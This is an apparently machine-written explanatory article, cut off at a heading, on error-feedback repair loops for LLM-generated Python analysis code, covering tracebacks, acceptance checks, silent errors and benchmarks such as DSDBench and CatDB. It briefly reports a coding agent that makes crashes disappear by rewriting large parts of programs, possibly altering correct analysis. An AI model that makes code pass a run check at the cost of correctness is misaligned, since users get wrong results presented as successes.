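# Can LLM-generated analysis code be trusted? Error feedback and automated repair in data science

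## How does a repair loop for analysis code work, and what does it check?

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are widely used to write programs that analyze data. A user supplies a table and asks a question about it in ordinary language, the model writes a short program, usually in Python, and the program's output becomes the answer. If the program crashes, many systems send the error back to the model and run the revised program, repeating this until a version runs without crashing or the attempts run out. Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026) call this cycle a repair loop in *Is Three the Magic Number?* and count it among the core design patterns of software tools built on language models. Tools for particle physics, brain imaging and general data work now use similar loops.

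### What an analysis script does

An analysis script is a program that turns stored data into a result such as an average, a chart or a prediction. It loads a file and cleans it, for instance by removing duplicate rows and handling blank cells. It often then joins the table to a second one, such as by matching sales to customers by customer number. Finally, it summarises the rows or fits a statistical model to them.

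Python programmers usually carry out these steps by calling libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. The standard one for tables is pandas, whose central object, the DataFrame, is a table with labelled columns. According to its *Package overview*, pandas can load files, handle missing values, join tables and perform "group by" operations, which split the rows into groups, compute something for each group and combine the results. The scikit-learn library, used for fitting models, has two basic commands: "fit", which adjusts a model to known examples, and "predict", which applies the fitted model to new rows. A model can closely match the examples it was fitted to and still predict badly on new ones, so in scikit-learn's *Getting Started* the user sets some rows aside as test data and measures accuracy on those.

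Each step involves choices that the user's question may leave open, such as which file to use, which rows to include, what a column means and which kind of average to take. *Fail Loudly* (Yan, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes turning a question into code as making a set of commitments about these choices. Python will often run the script whatever the model chooses.

### Exceptions and tracebacks

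Python's *Errors and Exceptions* distinguishes two ways a script can fail. A syntax error means the text is not valid Python, perhaps because a colon is missing. An exception is an error that arises while syntactically valid code is running, such as a division by zero. Unless the script handles the exception, the program stops and Python prints a traceback, which gives the exception's type, a message with some detail, and the lines of code that led to it.

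A traceback shows exactly which step failed but locates the mistake less precisely. In *Errors and Exceptions*, a Carpentries lesson for beginners, one function looks up messages by the day of the week, with the names stored in lower case, and a second function calls it with "Friday". Python raises a KeyError because that name does not exist. The last level of the traceback points to the line that did the lookup, but the wrong capital letter is one level higher, in the function that made the call.

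A more basic limit is that Python raises an exception only when it cannot perform a step. If the step is possible but wrong for the question, the script keeps running without a traceback.

### The loop, step by step

Most repair loops fit into a few lines of pseudocode:

```
prompt = the question + a description of the data
repeat, at most N times:                 # N is the retry budget
    code     = the model's answer to the prompt
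    feedback = what happens when the code runs in isolation
    if the run passes the acceptance check:
        return the result and stop
    prompt   = prompt + code + feedback + "repair this"
report failure
```

In *GNN-CB*, Hossen, Selim and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 18 machine-learning competitions and printed a short, simplified version of their control program. It sends the prompt, extracts the code from the answer, runs it, and checks the file of predictions that the code should produce. If the check fails, the program adds the traceback to the prompt and tries again.

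The loop runs the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do little damage. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), a study of engineering simulations, the sandbox has no internet access and starts afresh for each run, so a repaired script has to work from its first line without variables or files from earlier attempts.

Execution feedback is whatever the run reports back to the model, which can be an exception, a traceback, printed output, or the exit code (a number the program returns when it ends, with 0 meaning it ended normally). Systems differ in what they send along with it. The agent in *Automating High Energy Physics Data Analysis with LLM-Powered Agents* (2025) returns the error message with the original instruction, the failed code and a debugging prompt. *Sci-Mind* (2026), which describes a system for mathematical modelling, adds the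 plan the model settled on before writing any code, to keep the corrections from drifting away from the intended analysis. This precaution makes sense because a traceback doesn't show what the user wanted, and a model without the plan or the instruction would have to infer it from the code.

The retry budget is the largest number of attempts the loop allows for one task, counting the first. Without a limit, a loop could run forever or alternate between introducing a fault and removing it. Published limits are not always directly comparable, because some count programs and others count repairs. The limit of five in the control program of Hossen and colleagues includes the first program. Kiecker and colleagues tested up to ten repairs after the first version, a retry budget of eleven. When the budget runs out, the physics agent marks the trial as unsuccessful, while some other systems hand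 the case to a person.

### A repair that works

Suppose a file of daily weather readings has three columns: `station`, `date` and `rainfall_mm`. The user asks for the average daily rainfall at each station, in centimetres. The model writes:

```
import pandas as pd
rain = pd.read_csv("rain.csv")
rain["rainfall_cm"] = rain["rainfal_mm"] / 10
print(rain.groupby("station")["rainfall_cm"].mean())
```

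The third line misspells the column name. Python stops there, and the traceback, without the levels inside pandas itself, reads:

```
Traceback (most recent call last):
  File "script.py", line 3, in <module>
    rain["rainfall_cm"] = rain["rainfal_mm"] / 10
KeyError: 'rainfal_mm'
```

According to DS100's *Pandas*, a guide to common errors for students of data science, this message usually means that the column does not exist, and the remedy is to list the table's columns and compare them with the name in the code. The model can do the same if the prompt contains the column names. The repair prompt can be simple. The one in CoLLM, a tool for particle collider data by Esmail, Hammad and Nojiri (2026), instructs the model to note the error's type and line number, work out what the code is meant to do, find the root cause, and return the complete program. The second version of the rainfall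 script uses the name `rainfall_mm`, so it runs and the loop stops.

This repair is right because the file has only one column that the script could have meant. The correction restores what the script was supposed to do and changes nothing else. If the file had also contained a column `rainfall_mm_adjusted`, either name would have removed the KeyError, and the traceback would not have shown which was correct.

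### Four acceptance checks

The acceptance check is the test that ends the loop. Suppose the rainfall script reads a file in which a gauge failed for one day, and that day is recorded as −999, a conventional marker for a missing reading. Unless the script tells pandas that −999 means missing, pandas treats it as a number. At a station with 999 real readings that average 3 mm, the marker lowers the average to about 2 mm, and the script prints 0.20 cm instead of 0.30 cm. Acceptance checks come in roughly four strengths, and most of them would accept this wrong result.

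| Acceptance check | A script passes if | The rainfall script with the −999 fault |
|---|---|---|
| The program ran | it reaches its end without an unhandled exception | passes |
| The output has the required form | the result has the expected columns, data types or file name | passes, with one number per station |
| Unit tests pass | its functions return the expected output for small inputs that somebody prepared | passes, unless a test input contains −999 |
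| The result matches a known answer | the result agrees with a value from an independent source | fails |

The weakest check, whether the code runs, is common in tools for scientific analysis. The correction loop in CoLLM ends when the code executes or the attempts run out. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, the model may submit its work once the latest run has returned exit code 0, and the researchers measure correctness separately afterwards. *Sci-Mind* separately reports "code executability", the share of problems for which the code ran and returned valid output, but this score does not show how many of the programs are correct.

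Checking the form of the output is stricter than checking that the code runs, and it catches faults that a successful run can hide. In *NeuroAgent*, Zhong, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a system that prepares brain scans for analysis, and they added a second check because "success in execution does not imply correctness in science." After a script has run, their validator inspects the output folder for the expected file names and file headers. If something is missing, the model receives a description of the defect and rewrites the step. They also examined scripts generated without this loop for 33 preparation tasks. Code from the capable models was valid Python at least 97% of the time, but with GPT-oss, one of those models, only 24 of the 33 scripts also called the right tool, used the right folders and met the rules for the step. Even these stricter requirements cover only form, so a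 file with the correct name and header can still contain a badly aligned scan.

A unit test checks a program's behaviour by calling one part of it with a small input and comparing the output with the value it should return. For example, a test might check that 25 mm converts to 2.5 cm. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of, and Kiecker and colleagues concede that automated checks of this kind may not fully capture whether a program does what it is meant to do.

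Comparing the output with a known answer is the strongest of the four checks, though a faulty script can still produce the right number by chance. Studies of repair loops usually apply this check outside the loop. In *GNN-CB*, the models never see the test labels. Their code must produce a valid file of predictions before a separate program scores the predictions against the labels. Researchers can run this check because they chose tasks whose answers they already had.

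### Why a new analysis rarely has tests

In ordinary software development, the third check is routine. A function that sorts a list has to return a sorted list whatever the data are, so a programmer can write down the expected output in advance. *Unreliable in Practice?* (2026), a study of errors in generated code, reports that many benchmarks score a model solely by whether its programs pass a set of unit tests. Where such tests exist, a repair loop can act on a wrong output just as it acts on a crash.

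A repair loop for data analysis has less to check its output against. Software testers call a mechanism for deciding whether an output is correct an oracle, and Kanewala and Bieman (2018), in *Testing Scientific Software*, found the lack of one to be a central difficulty in their review of 62 studies. Some scientific programs are written to find answers that nobody has yet. Others have no single correct output because the underlying model is uncertain, or have requirements that stay vague until the exploration is well under way. Kanewala and Bieman also attribute part of the difficulty to habit, since scientists seldom write unit tests, and in climate modelling such tests were almost non-existent. The studies they reviewed all appeared before 2013, so these habits may have changed, but the lack of an oracle is still a problem because a user who asks for average rainfall doesn't already know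 the average.

An analyst can still test parts of an analysis, for example by trying the conversion from millimetres on three invented rows or checking a join on two tiny tables. But someone has to write those tests, and a person who turned to a language model to avoid programming is unlikely to. The model can write them itself, as the prompt in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* instructs it to do. Such tests help more with slips than with wrong assumptions, since a model that treated −999 as a reading in the script may well do so again in the tests. For a new question, then, the loop usually has only the first two checks, that the program ran and that the output looks as it should.

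### Silent errors

A silent error is a wrong result from a program that ran and passed the acceptance check, such as the rainfall average of 0.20 cm. Yan and colleagues audited failed runs of one data-analysis agent and found that most were silent errors. In one case, from a real benchmark, the task was to place two top-five rankings side by side. The agent merged the two tables without stating which rows belonged together, so the program paired every row of the first with every row of the second and produced a tidy but wrong table of 25 rows. In another case, the agent joined two tables by keeping only the rows with a match in both, which dropped one year of data.

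Whether an error is silent depends on the check as well as the code. A check that the combined ranking had five rows would have stopped the first of these programs and given the repair loop an error to respond to. Other errors don't change the form of the output. For example, if a script rescales a whole table before separating the test rows, some information about those rows reaches the model during fitting, and the reported accuracy can be too high. This is a form of data leakage, and a check on the output's form would miss it because the accuracy is still a single number between 0 and 1.

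Silent errors are much older than language models. Kanewala and Bieman describe subtle faults that changed a program's output without crashing it, and papers that scientists had to retract because of faulty software. A person who debugs a script by hand has to look at the data at least now and then, but a repair loop revises the program until no error is reported, and its user may see none of the versions in between. This leaves open what the user can conclude about the result from a successful run.

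## What errors does generated analysis code make, and can models trace their causes?

A repair loop can respond only to an error that shows somewhere. Some generated scripts are not valid Python. Others crash because of the computer they run on or the data they load, and some run to the end and return a wrong result. Suppose a file of home sales gives prices in thousands of euros but stores them as text, with a comma in the larger ones, such as "95" and "1,204". A script that has loaded this file into a table called `homes` can fail in any of these ways:

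| Where the error shows | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| When Python parses the code | `homes["price"].max(` | Python raises a SyntaxError before it runs any line |
| In the environment | `homes.append(new_homes)` | pandas 2 and later raise an AttributeError, because they no longer have this method |
| In the data | `homes["price"].astype(float)` | pandas raises a ValueError, because it cannot turn "1,204" into a number |
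| Nowhere | `homes["price"].max()` | pandas compares the prices as text and returns "95" as the highest |

The conversion and the maximum both go wrong because the prices are text. Whether the user sees a traceback depends on what the script does next with the column.

A silent error in one script can also crash another. In *When the Code Autopilot Breaks*, Morabito and Wu (2025) had language models write software that prepares data and runs small machine-learning models on microcontrollers. Some of the data scripts printed a success message and an output file path but never saved the file. The next stage failed when it tried to load the missing file, so the error appeared in a script that did not cause it.

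### Why type and column errors are common

*Text-to-Pipeline* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different errors occur when models prepare tables. Its benchmark, PARROT, has about 18,000 tasks based on real tables. Each task gives the model a written instruction, such as "filter some rows and total the rest by buyer", and the benchmark compares the result with a reference table. The models chose from 16 operations, and a fixed program translated their choices into pandas code.

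Across six models, type errors made up from 41.2% (GPT-4o-mini) to 54.5% (DeepSeek-R1) of failures. A type error here means applying an operation to a column with the wrong kind of data, such as averaging text. Semantic errors, where the model left out a step, invented one or got the logic wrong, were the second largest group, at about 27% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's remaining failures were mostly references to the wrong column or index (16.7%), with a few misused functions and wrong constants.

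These figures are shares of each model's failures, so a model can have a low share of semantic errors simply because it makes many type errors. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini each failed on a little under 40% of the tasks, so type errors affected roughly 21% of all tasks for DeepSeek-R1 and 15% for GPT-4o-mini. The mix of errors would probably differ in ordinary Python scripts, because the fixed translator leaves little room for syntax errors. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 34% when it wrote pandas code directly and 63% when it chose from the list of operations.

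Type and column errors are common in analysis code because each step changes the table that the next step receives. If two tables have a column called `date` and the script joins them by customer number, pandas renames the columns `date_x` and `date_y`. A later line that uses `date` then raises a KeyError, although the name was correct when the script loaded the file. A join that leaves gaps in a column of whole numbers also usually converts the column to decimals, so customer 1042 becomes 1042.0. If the script then converts the numbers to text, "1042.0" no longer matches "1042" in another table.

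A model that writes the whole script at once has to track these changes without seeing them. Ge and colleagues attribute many of the column errors to names that were out of date after a rename, a selection or a join. They also built an agent that carries out one operation at a time and looks at the resulting table before choosing the next. The agent raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 71% to 76% of tasks, but GPT-4o-mini stayed at 63%, apparently because it couldn't make use of the intermediate tables.

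### The crash line and the cause line

Because one step's output is the next step's input, the line that crashes often comes after the line at fault. The following script fits a model to predict a home's price from its floor area. This time the prices are all numbers, but one of the areas reads "85 m2".

```
import pandas as pd
from sklearn.linear_model import LinearRegression
homes = pd.read_csv("homes.csv")
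homes["area"] = pd.to_numeric(homes["area"], errors="coerce")
homes["price_eur"] = homes["price"] * 1000
LinearRegression().fit(homes[["area"]], homes["price_eur"])
```

The fourth line converts the areas to numbers. With `errors="coerce"`, pandas replaces anything it cannot convert with NaN, its marker for a missing value, so "85 m2" becomes NaN without any warning. The script continues until the model-fitting step on the sixth line, the crash line. There scikit-learn raises a ValueError because the input contains the NaN introduced on the fourth line, the cause line.

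The fourth line isn't in the traceback because the conversion had already finished, and a traceback lists only the function calls still in progress when the exception arose. This makes the case harder than the "Friday" example from the Carpentries lesson, where the mistake was one level up in the same traceback. Here the model has to work out where the missing value came from. If it looks only at the crash line, it may simply delete the rows with missing areas. The script would then run but leave out a home whose area was in the file.

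### DSDBench

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Stop at One Error?*, built the DSDBench benchmark to test whether models can find both lines. They took working solutions to data analysis, charting and machine learning tasks from three existing collections, then produced faulty programs in two ways. GPT-4o picked out lines that call data libraries and changed them so that the program would crash but still look plausible, for instance with a wrong argument or data of the wrong shape. A much weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote solutions from scratch and made beginners' mistakes such as forgetting an import.

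One injected error changes the line `y = imputer.fit_transform(y)`, which fills in missing values in `y`, the variable to predict. The faulty version stores the result in `X` instead, so `y` still has missing values and the program crashes several lines later, when it fits the model.

To label the errors, Yang and colleagues ran every program under snoop, a tool that logs each step of a Python run, and discarded the programs that finished successfully. They extracted the cause line, the crash line (which they call the effect line) and the error message from the remaining logs, and people then checked and corrected the labels. The result was 741 programs with one error each. Nearly half of the errors (356) were multi-hop, meaning that the cause line and crash line differ. The errors are artificial, so the proportion may be different in real scripts.

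Another 376 programs contain several errors each, 2.87 on average. Yang and colleagues made these multi-bug programs by combining errors from the first set. A model gets credit for a multi-bug program only if it identifies every error.

The models received the question and the faulty code, but no traceback, and could not run anything. They had to name the line that caused the error and the line where the program crashed, and predict the error message. The prompt specified whether to look for one error or several. For five of the models, the table gives the percentage of programs in which each model named the lines correctly.

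| Model | Cause line, one error | Crash line, one error | Cause lines, several errors | Crash lines, several errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 48.3 | 34.5 | 15.1 | 6.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.7 | 35.2 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 41.6 | 36.2 | 21.4 | 11.2 |
| GPT-4o | 39.0 | 34.3 | 20.3 | 10.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.2 | 14.2 | 3.0 | 0.0 |

All of these models found the cause line more often than the crash line. They were also about as good at finding the cause of a multi-hop error as of one that crashed on the line that caused it. A likely reason is that many injected errors look odd on their own. A reader can see that `X = imputer.fit_transform(y)` is suspicious without knowing where the program will crash, but predicting the crash requires following the data through the rest of the code. In a repair loop, the traceback supplies the crash line and the error message, so the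 model only has to find the cause.

The scores for programs with several errors are low partly because a model must find every error to get credit. If a model found each of three errors independently 48% of the time, it would find all three in only 11% of programs, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 15%. A repair loop also doesn't need to find every error at once. Python stops at the first crash, which hides the errors after it, so the loop can fix them one by one until it runs out of retries.

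Models' accuracy in tracing errors varied with the type of exception. For three models that Yang and colleagues examined more closely, 64% to 85% of the lines they named as the cause were right when the error was a NameError, which occurs when code uses a name it never defined. The range was 23% to 38% for a KeyError and 0% to 13% for a missing file. An undefined name is visible in the code, but spotting a wrong column name or file path may require looking at the data or the folder.

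Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did better on a small sample. DeepSeek-R1 found 49% of both the cause lines and the crash lines in programs with one error. When programs had several errors, o1-mini found all the cause lines in 35% of them, compared with 12.5% for DeepSeek-V3. The sample had only 40 such programs, so the difference is nine programs.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether diagnosing an error helps a model correct its code. GPT-4o's accuracy on hard analysis tasks rose from 29.6% to 37.0% when it revised its solutions using its own diagnosis. Two other models also improved, and the cause and crash lines generally helped more than the error message.

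However, a pilot study with coding agents suggests that a model can get rid of a crash without tracing its cause. The agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, repaired 48.9% of the programs with one error when it was limited to one single-line edit. When it could edit and rerun the code freely, it repaired nearly all of them, often by rewriting large parts of the program. Such a rewrite may remove the error but also change parts of the analysis that were correct.

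### Newer models and causes outside the code

The models in DSDBench date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much better at finding faults by reading code. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) put 610 one-line faults, such as a plus sign changed to a minus, into solutions to programming puzzles. In October 2026 they gave the faulty programs and puzzle descriptions to OpenAI's Sol 6.1 and Luna 6 and to the open-weight model Qwen 3.8. The models located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults without running any code.

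Daxerer and colleagues also rewrote the programs to make them harder to follow and less like anything in the training data, and accuracy stayed above 96%. When the models were allowed to run code, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 regained most of the accuracy they had lost on the rewritten programs. They relied almost entirely on short test scripts and hardly ever stepped through the program in a debugger.

Current models would very likely beat the 2025 scores on DSDBench. But the puzzle programs are easier to diagnose than most analysis scripts. Even among the hard puzzles, half the programs have 19 lines or fewer, compared with an average of 65 lines in DSDBench. The puzzle description also states exactly what the program should do, so a model can find the fault by comparing the code with the description. In the floor-area script, however, neither the code nor the user's question shows that one area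 is recorded as "85 m2".

*CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this kind of hidden information matters. It used 111 notebooks, which are documents with code split into cells that run separately, from the data-science site Kaggle. Each notebook had one cell that crashed, along with a corrected version. Models saw the cells that had already run and had to predict whether the next one would crash, and why. GPT-5 correctly predicted and explained 57% of the crashes from the code alone, and 71% when it also received a summary of the data in memory, such as the size of each table and the types of its columns.

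In one notebook, a model fitted to 58 columns received a table with 53. Both tables were loaded from files, so neither number appeared in the code, and GPT-5 wrongly predicted that the cell would run. When given the summary, it detected the mismatch. In a repair loop, scikit-learn's error message would have included both numbers but not the reason five columns were missing.

Finding that out means tracing values back through earlier steps, and some evidence suggests that models still do this badly. *Can LLMs Reason About Runtime Behavior?* (2026) tested models on whole software projects and found that they could often recognise what a piece of code does locally. But on questions about how values move through a particular run, their average accuracy was only 1–2%. The scoring required exact answers, though formatting differences explained few of the failures. A repair rarely needs such a complete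 account, and an agent that can run code can print the table after each step instead of working out its contents.

### Bugs from forum posts

The errors in DSDBench were all produced by a language model, and all of them crash the program. In *From Discussion to Execution*, Ayon, Wardat and Ahmed (2026) instead collected bugs that people had asked about on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. They took popular questions about pandas, scikit-learn and related libraries and removed those about crashes. After further filtering, two people agreed that 427 posts described a genuine bug. In most of them, the code runs but gives the wrong result, doesn't do what its author wanted or takes far too long.

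One user, for example, wanted to count how often each word occurred in a table of about 12 million rows. The code grouped the table by word and counted each group, which was very slow. The accepted answer used `value_counts()` instead, a pandas function made for this. The original code contained no mistake that Python could have reported.

Posts like this seldom include the data or a complete program, so Ayon and colleagues built a system called Reprodgen. One model reads the question and the accepted answer, generates suitable data, and writes one program with the bug and another with the fix. The system runs both programs, and a second model checks whether they behave as the post describes. Human experts confirmed 176 of the resulting pairs, which now form a public benchmark.

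On a sample of 203 posts, the best open-weight model reproduced the bug in 58% of cases and the fix in 52%. The figure for fixes is less certain because the second model, which judged the programs, scored only 0.50 out of 1 against human experts on programs with the fix, compared with 0.78 on programs with the bug. Judging code that runs without an error requires deciding what its author wanted, and even the experts often disagreed at first about whether a program reproduced the bug in the post. They reached agreement only after going through examples together.

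The accepted answer was important. In a smaller test, the model Gemma 3 wrote fixes for 29 bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub without seeing the developers' solutions. About 90% of its programs ran, but only a minority did what the developers' fix did. Ayon and colleagues also found that open-weight models often choose the wrong library versions, a common source of environment errors.

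These posts show that popular questions about data science include hundreds of bugs that a loop waiting for an exception would miss. They don't show which mistakes language models make, because people wrote the original code, or how common silent bugs are, because Ayon and colleagues removed the crashes on purpose.

### What exception names leave out

Many repair systems sort errors by the exception that Python raises. This is convenient because the traceback already includes the exception's name, but the name identifies the failed operation, which may not be the underlying mistake. Prices stored as text, for example, raise a ValueError if the script converts them to numbers and a TypeError if it divides them by 1,000. Different mistakes can also raise the same exception. An AttributeError can mean that the installed version of pandas lacks a method, so the code or the installation has to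 change, or that the script treated a column of text as dates, so the column needs converting.

A finer classification can separate some of these cases. CatDB, a system that generates machine-learning pipelines, distinguishes 23 types of error. But categories that depend on exceptions miss errors that raise none, such as the maximum price of "95". DSDBench has 224 ValueErrors and 140 KeyErrors but no silent errors, because its makers discarded every program that ran to the end. Ge and colleagues could count semantic errors only because they had a reference table for every task.

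## Do repair prompts matched to the type of error work better?

A repair loop that sorts errors by type can send the model a targeted repair prompt, whose wording and added information depend on the type of error. After a failed conversion, for instance, the prompt could include some values from the column. Many systems instead send the same request after every crash, which is simpler to build and avoids the risk of misclassifying an error.

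There is good evidence that repair prompts work better when they add facts the traceback lacks, but much less evidence that sorting errors by type helps in itself.

### One request for every error

The agent in *AIDE* (2025) writes machine-learning programs and repairs them as part of a wider search. It keeps a tree of Python scripts and can draft a new script, debug one that failed or improve one that works. According to *Illuminating LLM Coding Agents* (2025), once the tree has enough drafts, the agent chooses at random between debugging and improving. To debug, it picks a random failed script at the end of a branch, as long as the branch isn't too deep. *MLE-World* (2026), which builds on AIDE, adds that a language model reads the output of each run and reports whether the script has a bug and how well it scored on held-out data. When the search ends, the agent submits the script with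 the best score.

This procedure ignores the type of error, but it limits the damage from a bad repair. The depth limit keeps the agent from debugging one broken script forever, and the other branches remain available. Each debugging attempt still uses a run that could have gone into improving a working script. AIDE also puts a short preview of the data into every prompt, with details such as its size and column layout, so the model has some of the facts that a targeted prompt would add.

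CAAFE, the system in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science* (2023), has a narrower job. A language model proposes new columns that might improve predictions, such as a ratio of two existing ones, and writes the code to compute them. *CatDB* (Fathollahzadeh, Mansour and Boehm, 2025) reports that CAAFE skips feature engineering, the creation of such columns, when an error occurs. But according to CAAFE's own description, the error goes to the model for the next round of code. Both can be true if CAAFE drops the failed column and the model sees the error when it writes its next proposal. Skipping is reasonable here because each new column is optional, whereas a script that cannot load its data file cannot continue.

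*SAGE-Loop* (Gu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates several predictive models for a table and combines them. The system uses one type of repair prompt for all crashes and another for code that runs but predicts poorly. The crash prompt contains the exception message, the failed code and a reminder to return only valid Python. In the paper's example, the code raised a TypeError because it used a setting called `learning_rate` where Python didn't expect one. The prompt for poor predictions gives the model's score and the best score so far, and asks for a model of another type or structure.

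With correction on, all five of SAGE-Loop's runs finished on each of seven datasets. Without it, fewer than five finished on several of them. Correction could mean repairing the failed code or replacing it with a new candidate, so the experiment doesn't show how much the repair prompt contributed.

The repair prompt in CoLLM, the collider tool by Esmail and colleagues, lies between the two approaches. It lists common fixes for eight types of exception, such as adding a missing import after a NameError. The model receives the whole list after every crash and has to find the relevant fix itself. CoLLM uses a second model for repairs and runs it at a temperature of 0.9, which makes its answers vary. The model that writes the analysis runs at 0, so that the same request should produce similar code each time. Esmail and colleagues report that one or two rounds fix most crashes, but they don't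 compare this prompt with one that lacks the list.

Advice that depends only on the exception's name can be wrong for a particular script. For a KeyError, CoLLM's list suggests `.get()`, which returns a substitute value when a name is missing. In the rainfall script with the misspelled column name, `rain.get("rainfal_mm", 0)` would have prevented the crash, but the script would have reported an average of 0 cm for every station.

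### Local and global repair

*Flowco* (Freund, Berger and colleagues, 2025) varies how much of the program a repair may change. The user draws an analysis as a graph. Each box is one step, such as loading a file or fitting a model, and the arrows show which earlier results a step uses. A language model writes a separate function for each box.

Flowco checks every function for syntax errors, runs it and catches any exception, then compares the output with a description of what the step should return. For a table, the description gives each column's name, type and meaning, so a step that returns the wrong columns can trigger a repair even if nothing crashed. The repair prompt for a syntax error includes the error details, the step's code and requirements, and the expected output type.

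The first three attempts are local, so the model may rewrite only the step that failed. If the error persists, the user can start a global repair. A model then receives the whole graph and instructions to make the smallest set of changes that fixes the problem.

A global repair can fix errors caused by an earlier step. In the floor-area script of the previous section, model fitting crashed because an earlier line had turned "85 m2" into a missing value. If the conversion and the fitting were separate boxes, a local repair of the fitting step could only drop the home or fill the gap with an estimate, while a global repair could correct the conversion. But Flowco offers the global repair only after three local attempts have failed. If the first attempt dropped the home, the crash would stop and Flowco would not offer the global repair.

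Freund and colleagues tried Flowco on example analyses and with twelve students. Their study suggests that Flowco is useful to people with little programming experience, but doesn't measure how often local or global repairs succeed.

### How CatDB sorts errors

CatDB, by Fathollahzadeh and colleagues, sorts errors in much more detail. It generates machine-learning pipelines, which are programs that clean and prepare a table and then fit a model to it. Before asking for code, CatDB builds a catalogue that records each column's name, type, shares of missing and distinct values, and some sample values. It includes this information in the first prompt and uses it again for repairs.

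To design the repairs, Fathollahzadeh and colleagues examined logs of requests to several models and sorted the errors into 23 types in three groups. The last two columns of the table give each group's share of the logged errors for two models.

| Group | Examples | CatDB's response | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and packages | missing package, missing file | applies a stored fix without asking a model | 2.5% | 21.2% |
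| Syntax | invalid syntax, wrong indentation | sends the code and the error message | 2.9% | 2.1% |
| Runtime | ValueError, TypeError | sends the code, the message and relevant catalogue entries | 94.6% | 76.7% |

The loop works as follows:

1. CatDB parses the generated program and runs it on sample data. If there is no error, the loop ends.
2. If the error matches one in a local store of known problems, CatDB applies the stored fix. For a missing package, it installs the package.
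3. If the error belongs to the syntax group, CatDB sends the model the program and the error message with its line number.
4. For any other error, CatDB selects the catalogue entries that bear on the error and adds them to the same kind of prompt.
5. CatDB runs the new version and classifies any error afresh, until a version runs or the attempts run out. In one of the main experiments, the limit was 15 corrections.

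To see what the catalogue adds, take the file of home sales with prices such as "95" and "1,204", and suppose that one seller has entered "on request" instead of a price. A script that converts the column to numbers crashes. A repair prompt on CatDB's pattern would look roughly like this:

```
Task: fix the errors in this program
Code: ... homes["price"] = homes["price"].astype(float) ...
Error: line 4, ValueError: could not convert string to float: '1,204'
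Column data: price, text, 0% missing, samples "95", "1,204", "on request"
```

The error message contains only one value, because pandas stops at the first one it cannot convert. Without the last line of the prompt, the model might remove only the commas, and the next version would crash on "on request". With the samples, it can fix both problems in one repair. However, CatDB stores only a random selection of values for a column like this, so a rare entry may be missing from the prompt.

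The group names are somewhat misleading. The first group includes KeyErrors and divisions by zero, which often have nothing to do with the environment. The syntax group includes recursion errors, which occur when a running program makes too many nested function calls. If CatDB follows its published scheme, it handles a misspelled column name with a stored fix instead of the prompt with the column data, although the model would need a list of the columns.

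### What the logs and experiments show

The percentages in the table come from 20,868 logged requests for Llama 3.1 70B and 10,041 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Fathollahzadeh and colleagues collected while developing the system. The three groups add up to 100%, so the percentages show how errors divide among the groups, not how often the models fail.

Nearly 95% of Llama's errors were runtime errors, so sorting its errors mostly meant adding catalogue entries to almost every repair prompt. Sorting made more difference for Gemini, because stored fixes could handle about a fifth of its errors without another request to the model. According to Fathollahzadeh and colleagues, one round is usually enough to fix a syntax error, while runtime errors take up to four. They attribute 85% of errors to missing metadata or unavailable data, which would explain why the catalogue is useful.

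However, none of the experiments compares CatDB with a version that uses the same repair prompt for every error, so they don't isolate the effect of matching the prompt to the error. The closest evidence is a comparison with other systems on eight datasets, using three language models. CatDB produced a working pipeline every time. AIDE failed on three or four of the datasets, depending on the model. AutoGen, a general framework for language-model agents that resubmits its prompts after an error, failed on one dataset with GPT-4o and on none with the other two models.

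CatDB also cleans the data and gives the model more detailed instructions before it writes any code, which could explain its lead over AIDE. AutoGen's results suggest that a loop without targeted prompts can get nearly all pipelines to run if it has enough attempts. AutoGen had up to 15, though Fathollahzadeh and colleagues note that it also sometimes needed human help.

Another of their experiments, which varied the amount of column information in the first prompt, gives a reason to add information selectively. Prompts with only column names and types often led to pipelines as accurate as those from prompts that also included statistics. On a dataset with 478 columns, prompts that described more than 260 of them became so long that the models ignored some of the instructions. A repair prompt limited to the columns involved in an error would avoid this problem, but they tested only first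 prompts.

### Looking up the missing information

*Reliable LLM-Generated Programs for High-Energy Physics Experiments through Graph-Grounded Software Knowledge* (Sun, Liu et al., 2026) compares two ways to repair the same failed programs in a controlled experiment. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the programs in C++ using ROOT, a large software framework for particle physics. The tasks are typical of data analysis, such as fitting a curve to a histogram, and Sun and colleagues derived 275 of them from ROOT's official tutorials.

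The comparison used 113 tasks on which the first program had failed in a way that a repair might fix. Both repair methods started from the same code, error output and background material, and allowed up to five repairs. The simpler method, direct error feedback, gave the model the task, the failed program and everything the program had printed.

The other method, Error-RAG, puts a planning step before each repair. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which means looking up relevant documents and adding them to a model's prompt. A smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, reads the task, the failed program and its output, and chooses one of three actions:

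- repair the program directly, if the output contains enough information
- look up as many as three items, such as classes or source files, in a map of ROOT's code with about 49,000 entries
- stop, if the cause lies in the computing environment and new code cannot help

If the planner requests a lookup, the system checks that the items exist and puts their full contents into the repair prompt. The planner is explicitly instructed not to sort errors into types and to give only the next step. Error-RAG adapts the prompt to the individual failure without a list of categories like CatDB's.

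One program from another part of the study shows why a lookup can help. It still didn't work after five repairs, and its final version called `SetOption` on a class that has no such method. An error message can show that a method doesn't exist, but the model also needs the names of the methods that do, which are in the class's source code.

### Two measures of a successful repair

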